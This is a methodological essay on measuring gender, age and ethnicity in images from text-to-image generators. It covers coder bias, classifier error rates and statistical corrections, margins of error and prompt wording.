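High agreement doesn't mean the labels are right. If both coders assume that every surgeon in a mask is a man, they will agree on the gender of every masked surgeon, and their kappa will rise. Kowalska and colleagues make the same point about examiners who misread a grading guide in the same way.

An experiment on race and clothing shows how clothing that suggests an occupation could lead coders to make the same error. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) made series of faces that changed in 13 steps from White to Black. They showed participants each face in either business clothes or a janitor's uniform and asked them to choose "White" or "Black". Participants chose "Black" more often when the face appeared with the uniform, and the effect was strongest for the most ambiguous faces.

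In a second experiment, participants answered by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two buttons at the top. When they labelled a face in a janitor's uniform White, the mouse still strayed towards "Black" on the way, which suggests that the clothing influenced them even when it didn't change their answer.

The effect on the final answers was small. For a face that would otherwise divide participants evenly, the change of clothes shifted the result by around five percentage points. But the shift was always in the same direction, so adding coders would not average it out. If a generator drew the same ambiguous faces as cleaners and executives, coders with this tendency would count more Black cleaners and more White executives, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the difference to the generator. *Dress is a Fundamental Component of Person Perception* (Hester and Hehman,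 2023) reviews many other ways in which people use clothing to judge someone's social category and status.

The crop test described for age can also detect this problem, which kappa alone can't. The auditor checks whether the ethnicity counts for any job change when coders see only the faces.

For real people, researchers can compare observers' labels with how people describe themselves. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites American survey data in which the two matched for 98% of White and 96% of Black participants, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. This check is impossible for generated people, but the figures are some guide to which labels need the most caution.

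### The coders' own backgrounds

The clearest evidence on how coders' backgrounds affect ethnic labels comes from dating profiles. In *Shades of Race*, Feliciano (2016) had 29 students at a Californian university label the photographs in about 4,700 profiles of people who called themselves White, Black or Latino, alone or in combination. At least seven students judged each profile. Feliciano estimated how the results would change with the makeup of the panel, holding factors such as skin colour constant.

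| Change in the panel | Estimated effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| From all men to all women | White rises from 18% to 34%; Latino falls from 45% to 20% |
| From no Black coders to 60% | "Ambiguous or other" rises from 8% to 19%; White falls |
| From no Asian coders to 60% | Latino rises from 21% to 25% |
| Any of these | Little or no change for Black |

The gender effect looks enormous, but the estimate for all-male panels is an extrapolation, because only five of the students were men and at least seven students judged each profile. Few coders were Black, and all came from one campus. The exact numbers are therefore less believable than the general pattern, which is that a panel's makeup affected whether profiles were classified as White, Latino or ambiguous, but hardly affected which were classified as Black.

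Other studies disagree about the direction of such effects. Feliciano found no sign that coders were more likely to place people in their own group, but she cites an earlier study by D. R. Harris that found this tendency among White, Asian and multiracial observers. *The Development of White-Asian Categorization* reports that, in a small sample, White adults rated a range of White and Asian faces as slightly more Asian than Asian adults did, which is closer to the opposite. Feliciano reports that Herman's *Do You See What I Am?* (2010) found no effect of observers' characteristics. An auditor therefore can't predict a panel's bias from its makeup and subtract it.

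Coders' attitudes, as well as their demographics, can affect how they label faces. *Chicago Face Database*, which describes an extension of that collection to multiracial faces, cites an experiment in which participants who scored higher on a test of implicit prejudice were more likely to label racially ambiguous faces with hostile expressions as Black. If a generator draws security guards scowling and nurses smiling, coders with this bias could create an apparent ethnic difference between the two jobs.

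None of these studies tested AI-generated images, so the effects may differ in size for such images. The studies still give auditors a reason to recruit varied coders and to describe them. Even research on agreement often relies on observers who are similar to one another. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, seven of the eight observers identified as European American and the eighth as both African American and European American.

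### What to do with disputed pictures

Discussing disagreements is a sensible way for coders to correct slips, such as a mistyped code or a misread rule. It works less well when a picture is ambiguous, because the final label hides that the coders saw different things and may reflect who argued more confidently.

In the hospital study, resolving disagreements by consensus seems to have changed the age results. The kappa of 0.605 and the 226 disputes imply that the two coders had initially placed an average of about 36% to 39% of executives in the younger band, assuming that the kappa covers the same two bands. Their discussions lowered this share by 3 to 7 percentage points, to 32%, and moved at least two-thirds of the disputed executives into the older band. There may have been good reasons for this, but the shift is about as large as the gap between Imagen and Midjourney.

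A majority vote can distort results even when coders work independently. If 60% of viewers would call each of 100 generated surgeons White and 40% would call each Latino, a majority vote among three randomly chosen coders per picture would label about 65 of the surgeons White on average. With seven coders it would be 71, and with 25 it would be 85. Adding coders makes the distortion worse because a larger panel is more likely to choose the label that most viewers would choose. Counting each label as a fraction of a picture avoids this. If four of seven coders say "White" and three say "Latino", the picture adds 4/7 to the White total and 3/7 to the Latino total. On average, the result in this example is 60% White for any number of coders.

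Gisselbaek and colleagues pooled all three reviewers' labels, so 100 pictures produced 300 judgements. Pooling preserves the overall balance of opinion, but an even split between White and Latino could mean that half the surgeons look clearly White and half clearly Latino, or that the coders disagreed about every surgeon. Readers need the labels for each picture to tell which. An auditor who treats three labels for one picture as if they came from three independent pictures will also make the results look too precise.

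Feliciano accepted a label only if at least 60% of the coders chose it, and classed the remaining people as "ambiguous". If the form has an "undetermined" option, coders may differ in how readily they use it, so the rules should include example pictures. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "White" and "undetermined" the same as one between "White" and "Black", although the two mean different things.

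Dropping an unreliable label, as Flathers and colleagues did with ethnicity, avoids reporting a misleading number. But they thought the low agreement was probably due to the many figures who looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous, and the presence of so many such figures is a finding about the generator. They could have reported how many figures the two coders labelled differently and which labels the coders confused.

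For the labels they kept, the researchers analysed only one coder's data and used the other's to check reliability. Running the whole analysis once with each coder's labels would take little extra work. In the hospital study, this would show whether Imagen drew more young executives than Midjourney according to both reviewers or only one. Publishing the labels from before any discussion would let readers check this.

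## Errors of automated coders and how to correct for them

The largest audits produce millions of images, too many to label by hand, so they rely on automated coders. Auditors can estimate the software's error rates by comparing its labels with those of human coders on a sample, then use those rates to partly correct the final counts.

### What each kind of coder sees

A face classifier finds a face in the picture, cuts it out and picks labels from a fixed list. The usual choices are FairFace, trained on the photograph collection of the same name, and DeepFace, a set of networks trained on portraits. Because the classifier processes only the face, a background such as a corner office can't influence the labels, but the classifier also can't label a person who is facing away.

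Pictures without a detectable face usually drop out of the audit, and not at random. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, requested portraits with different emotions from eight generators and labelled them with FairFace. When the prompt named no emotion, the face detector failed on at most 1.8% of any generator's pictures. When the prompt asked for fearful people, it failed on 29.1% of the pictures from Wan2.1 and 20.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, often because the figures had their hands over their faces. The researchers replaced each failure with a new picture, which also removed cartoons whose faces the detector didn't recognise. If masks hid the faces of a generator's male surgeons more often than those of its female surgeons, replacing the failures would raise the measured share of women.

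DeepFace has a setting that returns a label even when the detector finds no face. Gupta and Brown used this setting, but it probably made little difference in their study because they report that faces were detected in all 8,100 images.

To classify pictures with CLIP, the auditor writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a woman", and CLIP picks the phrase whose numerical representation is closest to the picture's. It works on the whole picture or any crop, so clothes and background can affect the match. One phrase is always the closest, even for a picture of an empty operating theatre, so the auditor can't tell a poor match from a good one without checking how close it was.

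A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture. It can process the whole scene, and the auditor can tell it which person to label. Luo and colleagues chose a vision-language model for *BiasIG* because, they argue, face classifiers confuse the main subject with people in the background. The model can also answer "unknown" if the question allows it.

Vision-language models sometimes label things that aren't people. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, asked three small open models whether attributes such as gender and age group were visible in 8,000 photographs. For each attribute, they then re-examined 50 pictures where all three models had answered yes but the original human annotator had answered no. For gender, the models were right in only 18% of these cases, and most of their errors involved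 statues, drawings and dolls. For age group, they were right in 64%, because the annotators had overlooked real people. An audit of generated images could therefore count a painted portrait behind a chief executive as a person.

### Workers without visible faces

Vision-language models can label a figure with no visible face, but the label may be a guess based on little evidence. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured workers for each of 15 occupations and removed any with visible signs of gender. They then asked four open models from 2024 and early 2025 to describe what the person was doing, and three almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess "male or female", the models mostly answered "male".

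| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Pictures labelled male, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88–98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40–73% |

Suppose 20 of 100 generated hairdressers are facing away from the viewer. A model that labels 90% of such figures male would add 18 men to the count, even though a human coder could not tell the gender of these figures. The size of this error depends on the occupation, so one correction for the whole audit would not remove it. The simplest remedy is to allow "cannot tell" as an answer and to report how often the model gives it. Repeating the question after an "unknown", as *BiasIG* does, can lead to a guess instead.

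### *BiasIG*'s test of six coders

Before running their benchmark, Luo and colleagues tested six candidate coders on 1,000 generated images spread across their four racial categories, two sexes and three age bands. Ten trained annotators (three Chinese, two Black, two White, one Latino, one Malaysian and one Indian) labelled the main person in every image and checked each other's labels. Luo and colleagues then scored the coders against these labels.

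| Coder | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100.0% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

MiniCPM-V-2 was the best of the five untuned coders on race, but it was right about age no more than a third of the time. A coder that gave everyone the same age band would do as well if the three bands were equally common. An audit of several attributes therefore has to check a coder's accuracy on each one separately, because the coder's average accuracy hides such failures.

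Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, made a large difference. Luo and colleagues report using 195,028 images from FairFace, almost twice the number of photographs in the collection, so the figure presumably includes more than one version of many of them.

The researchers describe the fine-tuned model as "surpassing human-level consensus in ambiguous cases". Their test can't show this, because the model's score is the share of images on which it gave the annotators' label, so every disagreement counted as a model error. If perceived attributes are what viewers see, a model can't be more accurate than the viewers' consensus. It could still match that consensus more often than a typical individual does, but the published comparison includes no human coders. To test this, the researchers would have to score each annotator against the consensus of the other nine. For age,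 the model and the annotators disagreed on 48 images. A second panel could label those 48 without knowing either answer, which would show whether the first panel had made mistakes.

An auditor also learns little from overall accuracy about which errors the model makes. An accuracy of 98.6% on race means 14 errors in 1,000 images. If the four categories were equally common, 250 of the figures were White. Suppose all 14 errors were White people labelled South Asian, which is 5.6% of the White figures. In an audit of a generator that drew 95% White people and no South Asians, the same model would label about 5% of the figures South Asian. If all 14 errors were instead South Asian people labelled White, it would label none of them South Asian. An auditor needs the full table of errors to distinguish these cases.

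*BiasIG* leaves out Latinos, which makes the task easier and the accuracy higher. In the study by Wei and colleagues, 19 raters labelled 300 generated faces. They chose the race named in the prompt for 89% of White faces, 96% of Asian ones and 97% of Black ones. But they labelled Latino faces as Middle Eastern almost as often as Latino, and Middle Eastern faces more often as Indian than as Middle Eastern. A test without Latino and Middle Eastern categories avoids most of this confusion, but an audit of open prompts will still produce such faces, and the 98.6% accuracy does not measure the errors they cause. If 60 of 100 surgeons look White and 10 look Latino, and the classifier labels seven of those ten as White, the audit will report 67 White surgeons.

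Two other tests from 2026 give quite different results for CLIP. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that CLIP classified race correctly in 84.8% of a curated set of images, compared with 92.8% for FairFace and 88.4% for DeepFace. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), CLIP scored 95.3%, FairFace 95.7% and DeepFace 87.7%. CLIP's accuracy on race ranges from 71% to 95% across the three tests, which used different images and categories, so an auditor can't assume that a coder's published accuracy will hold in a new audit.

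The last of these tests used 1,832 faces from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", and took the prompt as the correct label. This avoids paying human annotators, but if the generator produces a White woman instead, a coder that labels her White is marked wrong. And if the word "Black" in the prompt produces unmistakable, typical faces, they are easier to code than the more ambiguous faces that appear when the prompt doesn't mention race. The researchers also kept only images in which a detector found the right number of faces, so the scores don't cover faces it missed.

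### How small error rates distort small shares

Two numbers describe a coder's errors for one category. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of figures in the category that the coder assigns to it. Specificity, $c$, is the share of figures outside the category that the coder does not assign to it. A figure belongs to a category here if human viewers would give it that label.

Let $p$ be the true share of figures in the category. The coder finds a proportion $s$ of them and wrongly adds a proportion $1-c$ of everyone else, so the observed share $q$ is

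$$q=p\,s+(1-p)(1-c).$$

Suppose 5% of the surgeons in 10,000 generated pictures look Black, and the software has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. It correctly labels 450 of the 500 Black surgeons, but it also labels 3% of the other 9,500 as Black, which adds 285 false positives. Although the software labels almost 97% of all the pictures correctly, the observed share is 735 out of 10,000, or 7.35%, and about 39% of the surgeons labelled as Black are false positives.

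If the generator drew no Black surgeons, the same software would still report 3%. If half the surgeons looked Black, it would report only 46.5%. The errors cancel out when the true share is $(1-c)/[(1-c)+(1-s)]$, which is about 23% here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that observed shares are always too high below this point and too low above it. Software errors therefore tend to inflate the counts of rare groups and make generators look more diverse than they are.

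### Inverting the formula

Solving for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat p=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

For the surgeons, this is $(0.0735-0.03)/0.87$, or 5%. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which 285 surgeons the software mislabelled, so an analysis of, say, how the Black surgeons are dressed would still include those 285.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate $s$ and $c$ by having people label some of the pictures, which adds uncertainty. If people label $m_1$ pictures in the category and $m_0$ outside it, and the software labels another $n$, the variance of the corrected share is roughly

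$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

With 2,000 audited pictures and 100 human-labelled pictures each from inside and outside the category, the corrected share of 5% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points. Auditing 20,000 pictures would only reduce the margin to 3.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Labelling 1,000 pictures outside the category by hand, instead of 100, would reduce the margin to 1.8 points. For a rare group, labelling more pictures of people outside the group therefore helps more than generating more pictures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose using the error rates from a small pilot sample to decide how many more labels of each kind to collect.

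If the observed share is lower than the expected rate of false positives, the corrected share is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to software that compares reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. The software had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so the corrected share is negative whenever the observed share is below 3.2%. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling the papers and the error rates 10,000 times and repeating the correction each time. An auditor of images could do the same by resampling prompts instead of papers.

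The quantity $s+c-1$, known as Youden's $J$, measures how much a coder's labels depend on the picture. It is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by $J$, so it multiplies any sampling error by five when $J$ is 0.2. No formula can correct the age labels of a coder like MiniCPM-V-2.

### More than two categories

With several categories, a confusion matrix $M$ replaces the two error rates. Each entry $M_{ij}$ is the share of figures in category $j$ that the software labels $i$. The observed shares are $q=Mp$, and the corrected shares are $\hat p=M^{-1}q$. In this invented matrix, each column adds up to 100%:

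| Software's label | Figures who look White | Figures who look Latino | Figures who look Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Latino | 7% | 45% | 40% |
| Middle Eastern | 3% | 35% | 45% |

If the true shares are 80% White, 15% Latino and 5% Middle Eastern, the software will report 75.75%, 14.35% and 9.9%, nearly doubling the Middle Eastern share. Inverting the confusion matrix recovers the true shares exactly. But if eight labels in an audit of 400 pictures change by chance from "Middle Eastern" to "Latino", the corrected shares become 78% White, 43% Latino and −21% Middle Eastern.

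The inversion is unstable because the last two columns are similar. When the software labels two groups almost alike, its labels contain little information about how many people belong to each, and the correction magnifies small chance differences. The White column differs clearly from the others, so the White share hardly changes.

FairFace has a similar problem. Wei and colleagues measured how far apart it places racial groups in its internal representation, relative to the spread within each group. The distances between White, Black and Asian faces were 6 to 7 times the spread, but those between Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces were at most half the spread. The researchers merged these last three groups into "Others". This loses the distinctions discussed earlier, but separate corrected counts might have been meaningless.

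### CLEAM, a correction from 2023

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, brought this kind of correction to image generators under the name CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). The models they tested are now obsolete, but their experiment is useful because they knew the answer. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two older generators that draw random faces without a prompt, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. The researchers also labelled about 2,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion. CLEAM then works as follows:

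1. Measure how often the coder is right for each of two categories, using labelled photographs of real people.
2. Run the coder on 30 batches of 400 generated pictures and record the share of, say, women in each batch.
3. Average the 30 shares and correct the average with the formula above.
4. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average and apply the same correction to both ends.

The table compares the share of women before and after the correction. The errors are relative to the hand-labelled share, so an error of 9.14% on a share of 18.6% is only 1.7 percentage points.

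| Generator and prompt | Coder | Hand-labelled | Uncorrected | Corrected | Relative error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 4.98%, 0.62% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 17.13%, 0.93% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 9.14%, 0.05% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 1.49%, 0.00% |

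CLIP's average accuracy was 98.7%, but it labelled 2.5% of men as women. In images prompted with "an individual", more than 80% of the people were men, so this error added about two percentage points to the share of women. Teo and colleagues point out that some earlier studies claimed to improve a generator's fairness by 2.35% or less, which is smaller than these measurement errors.

The published error rates don't reproduce every corrected figure. They give 62.6% for VGG-16 and 18.3% for "an individual", and the discrepancies may be due to rounding. Both results are still much closer to the hand-labelled shares than the uncorrected figures are.

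CLEAM's confidence intervals are too narrow for a real audit. They treat the error rates as exactly known, whereas the variance formula above includes their uncertainty. The 30 batches also came from the same labelled pictures. There were about 2,000 pictures for four Stable Diffusion prompts, or roughly 500 per prompt, so batches of 400 must overlap heavily. The intervals therefore describe that collection of pictures more than the generator. CLEAM also handles only two categories.

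### Comparing two generators

Much of the newer work on correcting for coders' errors comes from researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a coder's error rates once and reusing them to compare different models.

For example, suppose 6% of the surgeons drawn by generator A are Black, compared with 4% for generator B. The software has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.94 for B, perhaps because B's images are darker. It labels 8.2% of A's surgeons and 9.4% of B's as Black. If the auditor corrects both figures with A's error rates, the results are 6.0% and 7.3%, so B still wrongly appears to draw a higher share of Black surgeons than A.

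Fiedler found such a reversal in real data on two language models' answers to biology questions. One of the graders had a $J$ of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In simulations with a low $J$ and a large difference between models, the corrected comparison was worse than one based on the raw labels. Fiedler recommends publishing $J$ for every model, along with the differences between models and their confidence intervals. To do this for images, an auditor must have people label some pictures from each generator.

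Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that avoids dividing by $J$. People label a random sample of a generator's pictures, and the auditor adjusts the share they find by the difference between the software's share in the full set and its share in the sample. If people classify 6% of the surgeons in the sample as Black, and the software classifies 7% as Black there but 8% in the full set, the simplest version gives 6 + (8 − 7), or 7%. A refined version called PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight that reduces the variance. In Fiedler's simulations it remained accurate even with poor coders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for two categories.

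The choice of correction depends on how the auditor collects the human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that other methods can give biased results when the labelled sample differs from the full set, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the error rates are the same in both. An auditor might deliberately add pictures of a rare group to the labelled sample. For example, if 5% of the surgeons were Black, a random sample of 200 pictures would contain only about ten Black surgeons. After adding more, the auditor could still use the Rogan–Gladen correction but not the simple version of prediction-powered inference.

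### Error rates from real photographs

An automated coder's error rates on real photographs don't always approximate its error rates on generated images. Teo and colleagues found that CLIP's error rates on photographs of celebrities were a good approximation of those on generated faces. But Cho, Zala and Bansal report in *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL* that BLIP-2 identified gender correctly in 82.4% of photographs from Adience, a collection of real faces, and agreed with a human expert on 99.2% of generated images.

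Using the wrong accuracy rate could badly distort an audit's results. Suppose BLIP-2 labels 24% of generated surgeons as women, and we use its accuracy as both sensitivity and specificity. The corrected share of women is about 10% if we use its accuracy on photographs, but 23.6% if we use its accuracy on generated images.

The higher figure is not entirely fair either, because the expert skipped images whose gender was unclear. An audit that includes such images will have a higher error rate. But part of the difference may be real, because stereotypical faces are easier to label.

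Some generated images are harder to classify than photographs. Their dramatic lighting, smooth skin or painterly style may be unlike anything in a coder's training data. Gupta and Brown, who checked 50 of DeepFace's labels by hand, acknowledge this limitation. Facial expression also affects accuracy. Wei and colleagues found that FairFace recognised 80% of figures as White when the prompt asked for disgusted White people, but only 70% when it asked for happy White people. If 80% of both nurses and security guards looked White, but the nurses smiled and the guards looked disgusted, this difference alone would make the nurses' measured White share 8 percentage points lower than the guards'.

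The safest approach is to have people label a random sample of the audit's own images without seeing the software's labels. The sample should include enough images from each generator, and preferably from each group of occupations, to show whether the software's error rates differ between them.

### Ratings of stereotyping are a different task

Some audits use a vision-language model to rate how stereotypical a picture is, rather than to label the person's gender or age. A model that does well on one task may do badly on the other.

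*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of how stereotypical images were with people's ratings. It used three prompts for each scene. One left an attribute open, one added the stereotypical attribute and one added its opposite. Twelve student volunteers rated the pictures for 100 scenes from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extremely stereotypical), without knowing which prompt had produced which picture. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with those of the model Qwen3-VL and 0.78 with those of Gemma-4.

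The correlation of 0.65 between pairs of volunteers is too low a benchmark for the models, because an average of twelve people is less noisy than one person's ratings and therefore easier to match. Given that figure, one would expect a single volunteer's ratings to have a correlation of about 0.79 with the average of the other eleven, so the models were about as good as one typical volunteer. They may also have had an advantage, because the researchers had used the same two models' ratings to choose the scenes.

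Agreement depended on the subject. The correlation was 0.84 for both models on stereotypes about race, gender, profession and age, but 0.51 and 0.60 on other subjects, such as religion, disability and nationality. The volunteers also tended to agree less with each other on these other subjects.

A model's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings and still contain large errors. On average, each model's ratings differed from the volunteers' by about one point on the five-point scale. Qwen3-VL disagreed with the volunteers about which of the two opposite pictures was more stereotypical for 12 of the 100 scenes, and Gemma-4 disagreed for 16. One picture showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. The volunteers rated it 0.42 for gender stereotyping, but both models gave it a 4, apparently because they associated the trophies with men.

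Dai and colleagues also asked which of two attributes a picture showed, with "neither" as a third option, a question closer to a demographic label. Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 gave the same answer for 77% of the pictures and opposite answers for only 0.8%. In nearly all the other cases, one chose an attribute and the other chose "neither". For the prompts that left the attribute open, Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of pictures and GPT-5.4 in 37.0%. Two automated coders that almost never give opposite answers can thus differ by more than 15 percentage points because one answers "neither" more often.

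## Prompts, sample sizes and uncertainty

Even with perfect labels, an audit covers only some of the images a generator could produce, from a few of the prompts users might type. Gupta and Brown used a design that makes both limits easy to examine. They combined 20 occupations with five wordings and four versions of Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024, and generated 20 images for each combination. That gave 100 images per occupation and version, and 8,000 in all. The wordings included "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and some placed the person at work. They used DeepFace to label gender and ethnicity.

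| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Spread between wordings (points) | 9.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| White | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 16.1% | 13.3% | 15.2% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the share of men across the five wordings, averaged over occupations. Across all four versions combined, 76.4% of the images showed men. By ethnicity, 59.1% showed White people, about 16% Asian, 9.7% Black, 8.9% Middle Eastern, 6.0% Latino and 0.7% Indian.

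Half of the occupations, such as nurse and librarian, were historically female, but 57.6% of their images still showed men. The share for the other half works out at about 95%, so the overall result depends heavily on which occupations are chosen. With 15 historically male occupations and five historically female ones, the overall share of men would be about 86%.

### What the labels can support

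One of the two researchers checked 50 of the gender labels and agreed with 48. With a sample that small, DeepFace's accuracy could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. But even if it had mislabelled 14% of the images, and every error had labelled a woman as a man, about 62% of the figures would still be men, so the finding that men predominate would hold.

Differences between versions are less certain. The check covered only about a dozen images per version, too few to show whether DeepFace made more errors on one than on another. A difference in error rates could explain SDXL's four-point lead over SD 1.5. Gupta and Brown also ran every version at 512 × 512 pixels, although SDXL was built for 1024 × 1024, so its results may not reflect normal use.

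Nobody checked the ethnic labels. A White majority is plausible, given similar results from other audits, but the 0.7% share for Indian people is based on about 56 images and on categories that software often confuses. The rise in the White share from SD 1.5 to SD 3 Medium is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but it could come from DeepFace classifying faces differently in the newer version's style.

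### The margin of error of a share

Suppose a generator shows a man with probability $p$. Each image then counts as 1 (a man) or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent images has variance $p(1-p)/n$. For reasonably large samples, about 95% of averages fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value, which gives the usual interval:

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

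With 100 images and a share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05, or 9.8 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and reducing it to 3 points takes almost 1,070 images. Comparing two shares requires more images because both shares are uncertain. If two generators each produce 100 images and about half of each set shows women, the difference between them has a margin of 13.9 points.

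The formula also helps to catch mistakes. Gupta and Brown make two numerical errors, though neither changes a conclusion. They report that 76.4% of their 8,000 images show men, with an interval of 75.1% to 78.7%. The margin should be about 0.9 points, which gives 75.5% to 77.3%. The published interval is twice as wide, which would be roughly right for the 2,000 images of a single version, and its midpoint is 76.9%. They also report 68.5% men in 100 images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, which is impossible because a share of 100 images must be a whole percentage. Their figures for the five occupations in that test average 70%.

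The formula fails when a group never appears, because it then gives a margin of zero. SD 3 Medium drew no women among 100 programmers. If its true share of women were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 2.95%, so the true share could be as high as about 3%. This upper limit is roughly $3/n$, though that is slightly too high for small samples. GPT-image-1 drew no women among 20 construction workers, so its true share could be as high as 14%.

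### Images that share a wording or a seed

These calculations assume that the images are independent. But the 20 pictures from "a headshot of a surgeon" share whatever that wording contributes, such as a formal pose that makes men more likely. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two images from the same group and $m$ the number of images in each group. The correlation multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

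$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

For $m=20$ and $\rho=0.05$, the design effect is 1.95. The 100 images of one occupation then carry as much information as 51 independent ones, and the margin of error for a share of 50% grows from 9.8 to 13.7 percentage points. If none of the 100 images shows a given group, the upper limit for that group's share rises from 3% to almost 6%.

The auditor needs this correction to generalise to other wordings, but not to report only the average over those five. Few readers will interpret the result so narrowly, though. Adding images to the same five wordings helps less and less. With 200 images per wording, the design effect would be almost 11, so 1,000 images would give about as much information as 91 independent ones. Twenty wordings with five images each would be better than five wordings with 20 images each.

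Reusing seeds causes a similar problem. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds throughout, so each seed contributed to 400 of the 8,000 images. If images with the same seed had a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be about 5 and the overall margin of error would rise from 0.9 points to 2.1. Fresh seeds are therefore better for estimating a share, although reusing seeds helps when an auditor compares wordings within one model, because part of the random variation cancels out.

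Some closed products don't let the auditor control the seed. *CuRe* (2025), a study of cultural gaps in image generators, notes that DALL·E 3 has no seed setting and follows earlier researchers in writing a seed into the prompt. This changes the prompt but doesn't hold the starting noise constant.

Chance also inflates the spread between wordings. If wording made no difference and half the images of a job showed men, the share of men in independent batches of 20 would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For a job with 95% men, it would be about 5 points. The published averages of 9.6 to 13.3 points therefore include considerable noise. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance gives an estimate of the real effect. At a share of 50%, an observed spread of 13.3 points leaves $\sqrt{13.3^2-11.2^2}$, or about 7 points. Gupta and Brown's advice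 to test several wordings still holds, but the noise weakens the evidence that newer versions are more sensitive to wording.

### Many tests in one audit

An auditor who tests 80 shares against 50% at the usual 5% level should expect about four false alarms if every true share is 50%. Gupta and Brown adjusted their ten tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.005 times its rank (0.05 divided by the ten tests). That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of these significant findings are false.

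Of the ten tests, only the one comparing SD 1.5 with SD 2.1 didn't pass. The procedure doesn't correct for shared wordings or seeds, and it didn't cover the 80 combinations of occupation and version, 16 of which the researchers flagged as too close to 50% to call. The most extreme of these 80 results are also likely to be partly luck, and would probably be less extreme if the audit were repeated.

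### How wording changes the picture

As in the hospital-leadership study, prompting for "a photo of the face of an accountant" limits visual clues to the job. "An accountant at work" is closer to what someone might request to illustrate an article, but it tends to produce uniforms, masks and people facing away. The right wording depends on the use being studied, so auditors should choose it accordingly and use the same wording for every job.

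Prompts that don't mention gender can still suggest it. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used a language model to write ten neutral paraphrases for each of 12 occupations. Those for "model" included a dramatic pose on a runway, a close-up with minimalist make-up and athletic wear in a park. The make-up probably makes a woman more likely, and the other details also change clothing and setting. *Beyond Content* (2025) is closer to a controlled test because it keeps its four templates fixed and changes only the grammatical gender of the noun. But one template includes a smile, which could affect apparent age.

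The prompt's language can matter more than any of this. Klassert and colleagues compared English and German prompts in five models from 2023 and 2024. With German prompts, the White share rose from 67.7% to 96.7% in SD 3 Medium and from 69.7% to 81.5% in Midjourney, but fell slightly in Playground, from 91.5% to 88.2%. A German prompt may imply a person in Germany, or the model may handle German poorly and default to a narrower range of people.

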